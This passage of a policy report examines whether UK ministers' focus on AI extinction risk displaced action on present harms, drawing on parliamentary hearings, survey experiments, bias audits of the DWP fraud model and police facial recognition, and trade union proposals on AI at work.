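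They supported this with a timeline of the taskforce's move towards safety work and of changes to other bodies. In July 2023 DSIT announced the end of the AI Council, which had advised ministers and promoted the use of AI since 2019. In September the Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation, a government body, lost its advisory board. When the AI Safety Institute replaced the taskforce in November, the taskforce's work on AI in public services remained elsewhere in DSIT.

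Dame Wendy Hall, a computer scientist at Southampton, told the committee that the government had pivoted into "the tunnel of safety and security risks". Dame Angela McLean, the government's chief scientific adviser, disagreed, saying the work had remained balanced although the public rhetoric had changed. The peers found some programmes that supported her view. Viscount Camrose, the minister for AI, admitted that the tone had veered between innovation and risk. He said the government had closed the two advisory bodies to become more agile and had not lost interest in responsible innovation.

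The loss of two groups of advisers is stronger evidence of a shift than a change in the tone of speeches, because the displacement claim is about resources, including expert advice. But both groups had worked on the benefits of AI as well as its responsible use, so their closure does not show that work on present harms suffered most. Hall was worried about skills, adoption by industry and support for sectors that AI would disrupt.

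The committee's complaint only partly overlapped with the rights groups'. It wanted a more positive vision of AI's opportunities and "a more deliberate focus on near-term risks". Among those risks, it put the most stress on security problems, namely cyber crime, terrorism, child sexual abuse material and disinformation. It also asked for better assessments and safeguards against discrimination, bias and breaches of data protection.

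The peers did not want less work on catastrophic risk either. Their example was a disaster that killed more than 1,000 people or caused over £10 billion of damage. They thought such a disaster unlikely within three years but could not rule it out, and they worried that nobody had agreed on the warning signs. They asked the AI Safety Institute to publish, "as an immediate priority", an assessment of how one might happen. They also wanted mandatory safety tests for the riskiest models because they thought it naive to rely on companies' voluntary promises.

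The peers were dismissive only about existential risk, which they judged almost certain not to occur within three years and highly likely not to occur within ten. They said the government had a duty to monitor it but must not let it distract from opportunities and more immediate risks. They cited the opinions of several witnesses to support the claim that it was already a distraction. Their judgement about emphasis carries weight, but they did not measure how much work on present harms the government had dropped or delayed.

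Michelle Donelan appeared before the same peers four days later, after her department had publicly rejected their findings. Baroness Harding asked which risks the institute should act on now and which it should only research. According to the House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee's *Secretary of State for Science, Innovation and Technology* (2024), Donelan replied that some risks might be two years away and others two months, and that it would be "irresponsible" to put one category above the rest. She said bias, discrimination and possible effects on elections were already "front and centre" in ministers' minds, and that the institute would examine social harms alongside other risks.

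Uncertainty about timing is a good reason to prepare for several dangers at once. But a government that refuses to rank them in public still has to choose between them, because a researcher testing for cyber attacks has less time to test for bias. Ian Hogarth had already given the peers a clearer answer. He saw "a certain urgency to the national security challenge" and wanted to deal with that before turning to AI's opportunities.

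Donelan also told the committee that the press sometimes emphasised catastrophe because it made good headlines, and that the government's own language had always balanced risk and opportunity. Ministers did talk about opportunity constantly, as Donelan did in her speech at Google DeepMind on the eve of the summit. But Sunak himself had linked AI to extinction.

### Did people stop worrying about present harms?

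*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025) provides the best direct evidence on public concern. Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi, political scientists at the University of Zurich, ran three online survey experiments with 10,800 people in 2024. They registered their hypotheses in advance, which makes it harder to choose a convenient question after seeing the results.

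Some participants read five headlines, with short opening texts, about AI as a threat to human existence. Others read about AI's immediate harms or its benefits, and a control group read no headlines. Hoes and Gilardi had ChatGPT rewrite real news headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that differences in writing style would not affect the answers. They then asked participants to rate how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely those outcomes were, and how large their impact would be.

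The extinction headlines made people somewhat more inclined to think that AI could cause an existential disaster. Their ratings rose by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first study and by 0.25 in the third. If the displacement claim is right, ratings for present harms should have fallen at the same time. The table compares those ratings with the control group's. The adjusted P value accounts for the large number of hypotheses in the project, and researchers usually treat a value below 0.05 as statistically significant.

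| What people rated about present harms | Study and participants | Scale | Change after extinction headlines | Adjusted P |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause them | February 2024, 3,000 in the US | 1 to 5 | +0.18 | 0.00 |
| AI's capability to cause them | June 2024, 4,800 in the US | 1 to 5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| AI's capability to cause them | June 2024, 4,800 in the US | 1 to 10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
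| Their likelihood | May 2024, 1,500 in the UK and 1,500 in the US | 1 to 10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| Their likelihood | June 2024, 4,800 in the US | 1 to 10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Their impact | May 2024, 1,500 in the UK and 1,500 in the US | 1 to 10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| Their impact | June 2024, 4,800 in the US | 1 to 10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

Six of the seven estimates are positive, and the only clearly significant one points towards greater concern. Participants in the June study also rated AI as more capable of causing present harms than existential ones, and thought present harms more likely. They expected the two to have about equal impact if they happened.

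The exception came from the May study, the only one with British participants. People in it who had read about extinction rated the impact of present harms 0.42 points lower, though after adjustment the result narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance. The larger June study did not reproduce it, but all its participants were American. Talk of extinction probably doesn't reduce concern about present harms by much, though the evidence is thinner for Britain than for the United States.

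The design has other limits. Participants read only five headlines, far fewer than people see over months of news coverage, and by 2024 many had probably already heard the claim that AI could cause human extinction. They came from Prolific, a website that recruits people for surveys, in samples balanced for gender and ideology. They also did not have to choose between dangers in the ratings shown in the table, because they could give every danger a ten. Hoes concluded cautiously in the University of Zurich's announcement that discussion of long-term risks did not "automatically" come at the expense of alertness to present problems.

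A later paper suggests that talk of extinction may not compete well for public concern. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) argue that campaigns about existential risk have failed to mobilise people for long, partly because people avoid thinking about death and struggle to grasp exponential growth. Their message tests supported emphasising closer harms, such as lost jobs, damaged relationships and poor mental health. The researchers work at organisations that want more public engagement with AI, so they were interested in which messages work. They did not test whether hearing about one danger makes people forget another.

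Grunewald looked for signs of displacement in Google searches rather than surveys, using data from January 2022 onwards to estimate how interest in existential risk affected interest in other AI subjects. He found no clear effect on searches for algorithmic bias, the Ada Lovelace Institute or the Alan Turing Institute. For each standard deviation increase in interest in existential risk, searches for the Algorithmic Justice League rose by about 0.3 standard deviations, while searches for copyright fell by about 0.3 and searches for "AI ethics" by about 0.1.

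These estimates assume that no hidden factor influenced both kinds of search, and Grunewald admitted that such factors probably existed. Even so, a collapse of interest in present harms would have shown in the raw figures, but searches for algorithmic bias and AI ethics were higher after extinction risk became news in spring 2023 than between ChatGPT's launch and that spring.

He also checked whether charities working on present harms had lost money. In 2021 the Ford Foundation, a large American donor, had given the Algorithmic Justice League $570,000 over five years. In August 2023 it gave $1.33 million over three years, which raised the annual rate from about $114,000 to $443,000. The Distributed AI Research Institute, a critic of the large AI companies, also received a renewed grant that month at a higher annual rate. Harris announced in her London speech that ten foundations had committed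 an initial $200 million to causes such as workers' rights and preventing discrimination.

These figures make a sudden loss of charitable funding unlikely, but foundations can take months to approve a grant, so a loss might not have shown up by August 2023. The examples also come from American philanthropy and are poor evidence about a British department's budget. Grunewald disclosed that his work placed him closer to the people worried about existential risk. He came to think that the argument about distraction was itself a distraction, because people who agreed on the size of each risk would have little left to dispute. This goes too far, since two ministers could agree about the risks and still need to know whether a new institute was taking staff from a regulator.

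*Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of research, contrasts the Zurich experiments with work by Domínguez Hernández and colleagues, who argue that influential policy agendas can leave a "visibility gap" around documented social, political, economic and environmental harms. The review concludes that the experiments are evidence against a simple form of distraction in individuals, but that the effects on institutional agendas, funding, expertise and regulators' attention remain open questions.

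The two findings can both be true, because public concern is only one influence on ministers' priorities. Ministers also listen to advisers, companies and other governments, and they have limited civil service staff and parliamentary time. Participants in the Zurich experiments thought present harms more likely than existential ones, yet the Bletchley summit gave social harms one risk session in four. A government could neglect biased software while voters still worried about it, or regulate it well while newspapers focused on extinction. Only the laws that ministers passed or dropped, the money they spent and the powers they gave regulators can show which happened in Britain.

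## What UK policy did about bias and automated decisions

Critics who wanted ministers to deal with AI's present harms could find examples inside the British state. By 2023 the Department for Work and Pensions was using software to choose which benefit claims to check for fraud, and police forces were using facial recognition software to match pictures of suspects with photographs in police databases. Both programs were far narrower than frontier AI, and later tests found that both singled out some groups more than others. If talk of extinction displaced action on present harms, that should be visible in how the government handled systems like these.

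### Fraud checks on Universal Credit advances

New claimants of Universal Credit, Britain's main benefit for people on low incomes, can ask for an advance to cover their bills until the first payment. In 2024-25 the Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) paid 1.4 million advances, worth £0.8 billion. It estimated that between zero and £60 million of this was due to fraud and error. In 2021-22, before ChatGPT existed, the department began using machine learning to look for fraud, according to UKAuthority's *NAO raises questions over DWP use of machine learning*.

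The model learned from the outcomes of past requests. For each new request, it estimates the probability of fraud from details of the claim, and it sends the riskiest to an employee, who approves or refuses them. The employee does not see the score or know that the model made the referral. The department also mixes in some randomly chosen low-risk requests, so that staff don't assume every case is suspicious.

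DWP's *Universal Credit Advances Model* (July 2025), a fairness assessment, compares groups using two ratios. The first divides the share of a group's requests that the model referred by the same share for a comparison group. The second does the same for the share of referred requests that staff refused. A ratio of 1 means no difference.

| Group | Comparison group | Relative likelihood of referral | Relative likelihood that staff refused a referred request |
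|---|---|---|---|
| Aged 16 to 24 | Aged 35 to 44 | 1.67 | 1.21 |
| Aged 45 to 54 | Aged 35 to 44 | 1.35 | 0.86 |
| Aged 55 to 65 | Aged 35 to 44 | 2.80 | 0.58 |
| Non-UK nationals | UK nationals | 2.27 | 0.97 |
| People who reported an illness | People who did not | 0.37 | 0.55 |

The model referred the youngest claimants for checks unusually often, but staff also refused more of their referred requests, so the higher referral rate had some basis. People aged 55 to 65 were almost three times as likely as the comparison group to face a check, but those checks were little more than half as likely to end in a refusal. People over 65 were 49 times as likely to face a check, although they made up only 0.1% of the data.

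Staff refused referred requests from UK and non-UK nationals at about the same rate. Even so, if the same proportion of referrals is mistaken in both groups and the model refers one group 2.27 times as often, that group has about 2.27 times as many mistaken referrals per thousand requests.

The department thought there were "minimal concerns" of discrimination. It kept the model, which was nearly three times as good as random selection at finding fraud, and promised to retrain it to reduce the disparities by age and nationality. When the model referred a claimant and staff then approved the claim, the money typically arrived one day late. This is a small harm compared with losing healthcare, though a day matters to someone who cannot buy food. A wrongful refusal would be worse, but it would not show up in the statistics, which count every refusal as a correct referral.

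The DWP also could not test for racial bias, because too few of the people the model referred had answered its equality questions. Amnesty International told MPs that the department might have built systems that were "untestable for discrimination", as Civil Service World's *What is the cost of DWP’s UC anti-fraud algorithm?* reported.

The DWP was slow to publish any of this. The Public Law Project, a legal charity, used freedom of information law to obtain an earlier internal analysis, which found significant disparities by age, disability, marital status and nationality (Computer Weekly's *DWP ‘fairness analysis’ reveals bias in AI fraud detection system*). Parliament's Public Accounts Committee then concluded that the department had not done enough to understand the effects of machine learning. The department promised to publish its bias analysis after that criticism, according to Public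 Law Project's *DWP needs to assess bias in its automated systems says committee*.

The Independent Monitoring Authority (IMA), an official watchdog that protects the rights of European citizens living in Britain, has since accepted the department's case. It closed its inquiry into possible discrimination by nationality in August 2026. *DWP's fraud investigations, risk reviews and suspensions of Universal Credit* (IMA, 2026) explains that officials showed the watchdog classified material and assured it that nationality was not a risk factor in the model. That rules out the crudest form of discrimination. But a model that ignores nationality can still refer foreigners more often if it relies on other details that correlate with being foreign, and the department's own figures show that the model did refer them more often.

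### False matches on the Police National Database

The Police National Database lets British police forces search about 19 million photographs of people officers have detained. An officer submits a picture of an unknown suspect, perhaps from a security camera, and an algorithm made by the company Cognitec looks for similar faces. Forces run around 25,000 of these searches a month, according to the Home Office's *Accuracy and equitability evaluation of Cognitec FaceVACS-DBScan ID v5.5* (2025). A trained operator and then an investigator must check the results, which police are supposed to treat as leads, not evidence.

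The National Physical Laboratory's *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025) describes a test of the algorithm using pictures of 401 volunteers and a database of about 180,000 police photographs. When the person pictured was in the database, the algorithm put the right photograph first in 3,510 of 3,513 searches.

The system did less well in searches for people who were not in the database, where the correct result is no match. The police can set a similarity threshold below which the system returns nothing. At a threshold of 0.8, it returned a wrong face in 0.04% of searches for white people, 4.0% for Asian people and 5.5% for Black people. The rate for Black women was 9.9%. The rate for white people is so low that it must rest on one or two errors, which makes the exact ratio unreliable, but the gap itself is not in doubt. At a threshold of 0.9, the system returned no false matches but missed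 about 8% of the people it should have found.

People in the database who resemble the suspect are most at risk from a false match. According to Wilding and Boffey, in *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology*, no force had reported a wrongful arrest from these searches as of November 2025, but nobody knew how many people officers had questioned by mistake.

The same journalists found that police chiefs had known of the bias since September 2024. The chiefs raised the threshold, and the share of searches that produced a possible match fell from 56% to 14%. Forces complained about the loss of leads, and a month later the chiefs reversed the change. Two police and crime commissioners, who are elected to oversee local forces, said in a statement from the APCC, their national association, that the technology had gone into use "without adequate safeguards".

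Concern about extinction played no visible part in these decisions. The DWP wanted to stop fraud and the police wanted more leads, and both had adopted their systems before 2023. The claim that the focus on existential risk displaced action on present harms therefore has to be indirect. Perhaps ministers less interested in frontier AI would have given regulators the power, money or instructions to step in sooner.

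### Greg Clark questions Emran Mian

Greg Clark, the Conservative chair of the Commons science and technology committee, pursued this possibility on 8 November 2023. The King's Speech the day before had announced the bills for the last parliamentary session before the election, and none of them was about AI. Clark told Mian that nobody doubted the value of the work on frontier models, but that there were "here-and-now risks" to deal with at the same time.

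Harris had just said that America's new safety institute would give regulators technical guidance on problems such as algorithmic discrimination. Clark asked whether the British institute would do the same. Mian thought it was too early to say, but pointed to the Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard, a template for public bodies to describe the software they use in decisions. Clark replied that the standard was voluntary, that public bodies had published only six records in more than a year, and that the 2023 white paper did not mention it. Mian accepted that the government needed to do more.

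Clark then asked about regulators' powers, and Mian told the House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee that, in the department's assessment, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), which enforces data protection law, needed no new powers. When Clark asked to see the assessment, Mian asked if he could "take that away". Mian also could not say that day whether the Electoral Commission could act against election deepfakes. Clark said it would be a "remarkable coincidence" if AI had changed so quickly yet no regulator's powers needed adjusting.

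Mian said ministers had seen no evidence that regulators lacked powers. The ICO was already taking enforcement action over AI, and the competition regulator had studied the market for large models. Parliament had just passed the Online Safety Act and was considering bills on digital markets and data protection. He said the real gap had been in safety, which was why the government was investing so heavily there. Clifford added that, outside frontier AI, the technology mostly made familiar harms more common. He said regulators would need more people and skills to handle these harms, but not necessarily new powers.

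It was reasonable to spend new money on testing frontier models if nobody in government could do it and several regulators already covered discrimination. But this argument depends on the regulators being able to handle discrimination, and Mian could not produce the assessment that was supposed to show that they could.

The police case has since exposed a weakness in his answer, because a regulator with ample powers may still be unable to use them on a fault that nobody has told it about. In the ICO's *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025), deputy commissioner Emily Keaney said the regulator had learned of the bias only the week before, despite regular contact with the Home Office and the police. Police chiefs had known for more than a year.

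Existing powers have had some effect, though. The ICO audited five police forces that used facial recognition and made 107 recommendations, and the forces accepted all of them at least in part (Local Government Lawyer's *Police forces must make sure there is clear senior oversight*). Essex Police had already paused its live facial recognition cameras before its audit because of possible inaccuracy and bias (ICO's *Why data protection lies at the heart of responsible police use*, 2026).

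By late 2026 ministers no longer thought this was enough. On 4 November, in the Home Office's *Stronger laws for police using facial recognition technology* (2026), the government called the existing rules a "vast patchwork" and promised a specific law on facial recognition, compulsory independent tests for bias, and a watchdog that could ask a court to stop a force from using the technology. A week later the police inspectorate reported that the database's algorithm was still more likely to wrongly flag people from ethnic minorities. Some investigators also did not know that a match was not evidence, according to Bot Mutiny's *UK Police Inspectors Warn Retrospective Facial Recognition Risks Wrongful Arrests* (2026). The Home Office expected forces to start replacing the algorithm in 2027 with one that had shown no bias in tests. In this field at least, the evidence supports Clark's suspicion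 more than Mian's confidence.

### £100 million for the institute, £10 million for regulators

Mian told MPs that the government would keep funding the AI Safety Institute at the same level, £100 million over two financial years, until the end of the decade. In February 2024 Donelan told the House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee about a £10 million fund to help regulators deal with AI, including by building their skills. The institute's funding was ten times as large, which looks like a sign that the focus on existential risk displaced work on other AI harms.

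The gap in funding between the regulators and the AI Safety Institute is weaker evidence of the government's priorities than it looks. The £10 million added to regulators' existing budgets, which already paid for staff who dealt with discrimination and privacy, while the institute had to start almost from nothing. The institute's work is also expensive, because AI researchers command high salaries and testing large models takes a lot of computing power.

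The taskforce's first £100 million predated the extinction statement. When the taskforce turned to safety, it gave up work on using AI in public services. Nobody had set the money aside for protecting people from biased software.

Frontier safety was also far from the government's largest AI expense. Donelan told the same peers that the government had put more than £1.5 billion into computing power. The DWP was spending about £70 million over three years on advanced analytics, including its fraud models, and hoped to save £6.1 billion by 2030-31. The Home Office later spent £11 million on tripling the number of facial recognition vans, slightly more than the whole fund Donelan had announced for regulators. If regulators were short of money, departments' spending on automated systems is at least as plausible a cause as spending on frontier model testing.

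Critics would have a stronger case if they could name a regulator that lost staff to the institute, or a funding bid that the Treasury refused because the money had gone to the taskforce. The ratio does support the more modest complaint that regulators had too few resources. Mian himself said that regulators needed better skills whether or not Parliament passed a new law, and £10 million is a small sum to split among many regulators.

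### The decision not to legislate came first

The most serious problem for the displacement claim is timing. The white paper, which ruled out a new AI law and left bias to existing regulators, came out two months before the extinction statement, and the transparency standard had been voluntary since 2021. The government would probably have kept the same policy even if nobody had mentioned extinction that summer.

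If the focus on existential risk displaced anything, it was most likely a legal duty on regulators to take account of the white paper's principles, which included fairness and a right to redress. Ministers had expected to create this duty if experience showed a need, but the King's Speech did not include it. When Clark asked why, Mian gave two reasons unrelated to frontier AI: the government was still consulting, and regulators were already acting as if they had the duty.

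Critics could reply that the turn to existential risk gave the government an excuse for inaction on biased software, even if it did not cause that inaction. Hosting a world summit on AI could make a government look busy even if it did nothing about bias. An exchange at the hearing fits this suggestion. Tracey Crouch, a Conservative MP, asked whether Britain was falling behind other countries in regulating AI, and Mian began by praising its "really strong first steps" in testing frontier models. This did not address her question about regulation, though he went on to talk about regulators as well.

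The excuse theory explains how officials defended the policy better than it explains the policy. In February 2024 Donelan told peers that she did not want a law that would be out of date by the time it took effect. She applied this reasoning equally to frontier models and biased software, and her government legislated on neither. If ministers had dropped a law on present harms because they cared more about extinction, they would probably have passed a law on extinction risk.

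The government also took two steps on present harms while its focus on existential risk was at its height. The Home Office commissioned the bias tests on the police algorithm in winter 2023, around the time of the summit, though it was also planning a large increase in facial recognition searches. In February 2024, three months after Clark's questions, ministers announced that central government would have to use the transparency standard. The summit may even have helped, because MPs held the November hearing to discuss it, and Clark complained there about how few records public bodies had published.

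### The transparency standard becomes compulsory

Compliance was poor at first. Tech Monitor reported that in late 2024 the official register listed nine tools, although other records suggested that public authorities were using at least 55. Peter Kyle, Labour's technology secretary, admitted that the public sector "hasn’t taken seriously enough" the need to be open about algorithms. That December, the UK government's *Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard (ATRS) Mandatory Scope and Exemptions Policy* (2024) set out which bodies and tools the requirement covered.

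Publication then sped up. The register held 59 records by May 2025, according to Data in government's *Making the Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard (ATRS) mandatory across government* (2025), and 125 when *Designing transparency for government AI* appeared on the OECD's AI website in 2026. Tesseract Academy's *Algorithmic transparency corpus* gives an undated count of 136 records from 73 public bodies.

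The DWP published a record for its fraud model on 16 December 2025, about four years after it began using machine learning on Universal Credit advances. The record, *Universal Credit Advances Model*, explains the model's purpose and the role of staff. But the department withheld 17 entries, including how often it uses the model and what data it trained the model on, citing a legal exemption for law enforcement. Fraudsters could exploit some of those details, but without them outsiders cannot check the department's claims.

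### New rules on automated decisions, but no AI bill

The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 relaxed the law on decisions that software makes alone. Previously, an organisation could make such a decision with serious consequences for someone only if a contract, a specific law or the person's explicit consent allowed it. The Act lifts this restriction in most cases but keeps it for sensitive data, such as information about health or ethnicity. Organisations must tell people about the decision and let them challenge it and ask for a human to step in.

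This change loosened the rules on automated decisions but added safeguards. It is hard to attribute the loosening to fear of extinction, because Boris Johnson's government had consulted in 2021 on removing the restriction altogether. The new safeguards do little for people flagged by the fraud model or the police algorithm. They apply only when no human is meaningfully involved, and in both systems an employee makes the final decision.

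Labour promised in July 2024 to regulate the developers of the most powerful AI models, but had published no bill by the end of 2025. The promised law would have covered only frontier AI, so it would not have applied to the software an employer uses to shortlist job applicants.

### The institute drops bias

In February 2025 Kyle renamed the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. His department announced that the institute would not focus on bias or freedom of speech, and would concentrate on serious risks with security implications, such as chemical and biological weapons, cyber attacks, fraud and child sexual abuse. Kyle called the change a logical next step and said the institute's work would stay the same. Michael Birtwistle, of the Ada Lovelace Institute, said he was deeply concerned that the government had explicitly cut bias from the institute's remit.

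The removal of bias is the clearest case of the government dropping a present harm from its safety work. In 2023 Clifford cited the taskforce's experiment on social class as proof that bias belonged in the programme, and Donelan promised peers that the institute would examine social harms. But the decision is poor evidence that talk of extinction in 2023 was responsible. National security and crime replaced bias, and two of the new priorities, fraud and child abuse, were themselves present harms. A different government also made the decision, more than a year after Bletchley.

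The institute still studied some social questions. Its December 2025 trends report covered political persuasion by AI and people's emotional reliance on chatbots. In a survey included in the report, a third of British respondents said they had used AI for companionship, emotional support or social interaction in the previous year.

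## Jobs and working conditions: the unions' case

Trade unions thought ministers had overlooked AI's effect on work. Two days before the Bletchley summit, Kate Bell, assistant general secretary of the Trades Union Congress (TUC), said in a statement that AI was already making "life-changing decisions" about how people worked, whom employers hired and who lost their jobs.

Andrew Pakes, deputy general secretary of Prospect, a union for professionals and specialists, criticised the talk of catastrophe more directly. In Davenport's interview *Andrew Pakes of Prospect union*, he called "apocalyptic visions" of AI a convenient way to overlook what everyday AI was doing to people's working lives. He accused the government of doing this deliberately, but gave no evidence of a plan.

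Neither union opposed AI. Pakes called himself a "tech optimist" and quoted a saying from Swedish unions that workers should fear the old machines, not the new ones. Mary Towers, who led the TUC's work on the use of AI to manage people, told the Royal Academy of Engineering that the risks of artificial general intelligence deserved attention, as long as nobody overlooked the immediate ones.

Their case combined three issues:

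- **Job losses:** an employer uses AI to do work that it used to pay people for.
- **Algorithmic management:** an employer uses software to hire, schedule, monitor or dismiss people.
- **Bargaining:** workers want a say before their employer brings in either kind of system.

Job cuts and workplace monitoring can happen independently. Bargaining matters for both, but a right to discuss a new system does not guarantee that workers can stop it.

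### More deliveries in the same shift

The Institute for the Future of Work (IFOW), a research body, held a conference on AI and jobs in the week of the summit. A representative of the Communication Workers Union said there that postal workers faced demands to make more deliveries in each shift, which harmed their wellbeing and brought no extra pay. IFOW's *AI as Co-Pilot?* (2023) called this a classic example of work intensification, in which an employer uses AI to fit more tasks into the same hours. Some employers enforce the new pace by withholding pay or further work.

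If new algorithmic management software raises a postal worker's target from 400 deliveries a shift to 460, the employer gets 15% more deliveries for the same wage, and the worker's pay per delivery falls by 13%. This change would not show up in redundancy figures, because nobody on that round has lost a job. But if the amount of post stays the same, the employer needs fewer rounds, and the software leads to job losses too.

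The postal case rests on a union representative's testimony. IFOW's account does not name the software, quantify the increase in deliveries or include the employer's reply. Towers said secrecy about these systems was part of the problem, because workers struggle to challenge software they know little about. This secrecy may explain why the evidence is thin, but it does not show how common the harm is.

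People outside the unions also worried about working conditions. British Safety Council's *Working people should have say in AI* reported that Lawrence Webb, president of the Institution of Occupational Safety and Health, thought AI could make workers safer but warned in October 2023 that inexperienced employers might use it in ways that endangered their staff.

### Sunak's "co-pilot"

In his Royal Society speech, Sunak promised that AI would bring new jobs and investment, but he did not mention job losses. As a public-sector example, he cited the preparation of document bundles for benefits tribunals, saying that about 11 bundles had once taken a week's work and now took less than an hour.

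Sunak presented this as a way to clear backlogs, and while a backlog remains, faster work need not put anyone out of work. But once it is cleared, the government must find other work for the staff or employ fewer of them. Prospect complained that the speech had left out the direct effect on jobs, according to Bectu's *No review of AI legislation can be effective without proper consultation*.

When journalists raised the subject after the speech, Sunak replied that AI "doesn't just automate and take people's jobs" and that people should think of it as a co-pilot (LBC's *Sunak* (2023)). He accepted that the labour market would change and said the best protection he could offer was a world-class education system.

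He gave much the same answer when the summit closed on 2 November, saying that AI could help almost everybody work "better, faster, quicker" (Heren, 2023, *AI should be seen as a 'co-pilot'*).

That evening Sunak interviewed Elon Musk in London and asked him what AI would do to jobs. Musk predicted that a point would come "when no job is needed" (Forrest, 2023, *Sunak clashes with Elon Musk*). Sunak was uneasy. He said he believed work gave people meaning and asked where they would find a sense of purpose without it. He then returned to co-pilots and education.

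Sunak's answers on jobs covered only part of what the unions had raised. Better schools may help the next generation find work, but they do little for a 50-year-old whose employer has just replaced her, or for a postal worker with an impossible target. The Conservatives had also weakened adult training by scrapping the Union Learning Fund, a scheme for skills at work. Labour's chancellor restored it in September 2026, according to the TUC (2026).

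IFOW thought the co-pilot comparison suited people who already had well-paid jobs and a good deal of independence. It also asked how AI would make things cheaper, as Sunak promised, if it did not replace workers. One possibility is that the same people produce more in the same time, which might mean less paperwork for a lawyer but a longer round for a postal worker.

### Labour disruption in the summit papers

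Baroness O'Grady, a former TUC leader, asked the government whether the summit would address hiring and firing by AI, intrusive surveillance and discrimination at work. Viscount Camrose, the minister for AI, replied on 26 October that the summit was "not focused on AI's impact on the labour market and workers' rights", though he said the government took these risks extremely seriously. He cited the white paper's fairness principle and existing law, including the Equality Act, data protection law and employment tribunals (Parallel Parliament, *Employment*, 2023).

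The UK government's discussion paper for delegates had a short section on labour market disruption, which listed IT, finance and law as the most exposed sectors. It also warned about biased decisions in recruitment. But none of the eight roundtables was about work. The government's summaries of the roundtables mention economic opportunities and skills only in passing, and ministers' later statement to Parliament named disinformation and inequality as the wider issues that delegates had discussed.

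The government had a reasonable case for leaving algorithmic management out of the summit, because much of the software is simpler than frontier AI and each country has its own employment law.

The case for leaving out job losses was much weaker. Employers value general-purpose models because they can do many kinds of work. A system capable enough to seize critical infrastructure could probably also do most office jobs, so anyone who took Sunak's warning about superintelligence seriously had reason to expect mass unemployment first. Yet officials had left mass automation, like bias, to other bodies.

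### The TUC drafts its own law

The TUC had already begun work on an alternative in September 2023, when it set up a taskforce with lawyers at Cloisters Chambers and the Minderoo Centre for Technology and Democracy at Cambridge. Bell and Gina Neff, the centre's director, chaired an advisory committee that included MPs from several parties, unions, the Ada Lovelace Institute and the technology trade body techUK. The taskforce published a draft bill on 18 April 2024.

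*Artificial Intelligence (Regulation and Employment Rights) Bill*, by the barristers Robin Allen and Dee Masters, attached most of the new duties to "high-risk" decisions. These are decisions that an employer makes with help from AI and that could affect someone's legal rights or have a similarly significant effect. The table sets out the main duties.

| Stage | What the employer would have to do | Deadline |
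|---|---|---|
| Before using a system | Assess the risks to health and safety, equality, data protection and human rights | Before the first high-risk decision, then at least every 12 months |
| Before using a system | Share the assessment with staff, listen to their concerns and discuss how to fix any problems | At least one month before the first decision, then every 12 months |
| Once a system is in use | List it in a register that workers and jobseekers can read | Within three months of first use |
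| After a decision that harms someone | Explain the decision to that person in writing, free of charge | Within 28 days of a request |
| After a decision that harms someone | Have a trained person with the power to change the decision reconsider it | Within 28 days of a request |

Workers could take an employer that broke these rules to an employment tribunal. In a discrimination case, the employer would have to prove that its AI had not discriminated. An employer that had bought its AI could defend itself by showing that it had audited the system thoroughly and put safeguards in place.

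The draft would also ban the harmful use of software designed to read people's emotions, and class a dismissal as automatically unfair if the employer relied unfairly on AI. Employees would gain a right to ignore work messages outside their agreed hours. Unions would gain access to the data employers collect about their members, and employers would have to consult unions about high-risk systems.

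These rules would address a weakness in Camrose's reply. The Equality Act already bans discrimination in hiring, but a rejected applicant is unlikely to bring a claim if she doesn't know that software marked her down. The register and the right to an explanation would help her find out.

In the postal case, if workers could lose pay or their jobs for missing the new target, managers would probably have to assess the system and discuss it with staff a month in advance. They could still introduce it over staff objections, because the draft gives workers a right to be consulted but no veto. Towers wanted unions to win more through collective agreements, including committees to scrutinise new systems and a right to reject some uses of AI.

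The draft offers less protection against job losses. If a manager decided without help from software to replace ten translators with a chatbot, most of the duties in the table would not apply, because AI played no part in the decision.

The TUC cited a poll in which 69% of working adults agreed that employers should have to consult staff before introducing technologies such as AI. YouGov surveyed 2,324 adults for the poll in April 2024 (TUC, 2024). Respondents did not have to weigh the bill's protections against their cost to employers.

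The government did not back the draft. It had recently confirmed that it had no plans for any AI legislation, as Linklaters' *What might AI regulation in the UK workplace look like?* noted. DSIT did publish guidance on using AI responsibly in recruitment, according to Taylor Wessing (2024).

### The same gap under Labour

As with biased software, the timing is evidence against the claim that the focus on extinction risk drew attention away from AI's effects on workers. The white paper had left AI at work to existing regulators before ministers turned to extinction risk, and the government elected in 2024 did not fill the gap.

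Labour's Employment Rights Act 2025 made wide-ranging changes to rights at work but did not adopt the scheme in the TUC's draft. The safeguards in the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 would not normally help a worker whose manager dismisses her on a program's advice. The TUC's draft would cover that case, which is probably more common than dismissal by software alone.

Unions were still asking for much the same things in 2026. That summer, Aegis the Union used its finance-sector campaign, *AI Starts with Workers*, to call for new legislation and for employers to engage with the union over AI. In November the Welsh arm of the TUC, drawing on a workshop with 20 union representatives, complained that employers often left workers out of discussions about introducing AI (Shipton, 2026, *Employees must have a say before AI is introduced to workplaces*).

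The claim that existential risk displaced employment issues is more convincing for the summit itself, because ministers chose its subjects and could have included work. In the same week, President Biden issued an executive order on AI that included measures on jobs and workers' rights, while his administration was also setting up a safety institute.

### What has happened to jobs since

British ministers have since given job losses more attention. A new AI and Future of Work Unit reviewed the evidence in the government's *Assessment of AI capabilities and the impact on the UK labour market* (January 2026). The assessment cited an estimate that about 70% of British workers are in occupations where AI could do or improve some of the tasks. AI seemed more likely to help the worker in roughly half of these cases, and more likely to do the work instead in the other half.

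Some of the figures are worrying:

- Between 2022 and 2025, job adverts fell by 38% in the occupations most exposed to AI and by 21% in the least exposed.
- In 2024, the number of 16- to 24-year-olds working in computer programming fell by 44%.
- A separate study linked each standard deviation of exposure to a 3.9% fall in adverts. The fall was concentrated in well-paid occupations, and adverts recovered after about 20 months.

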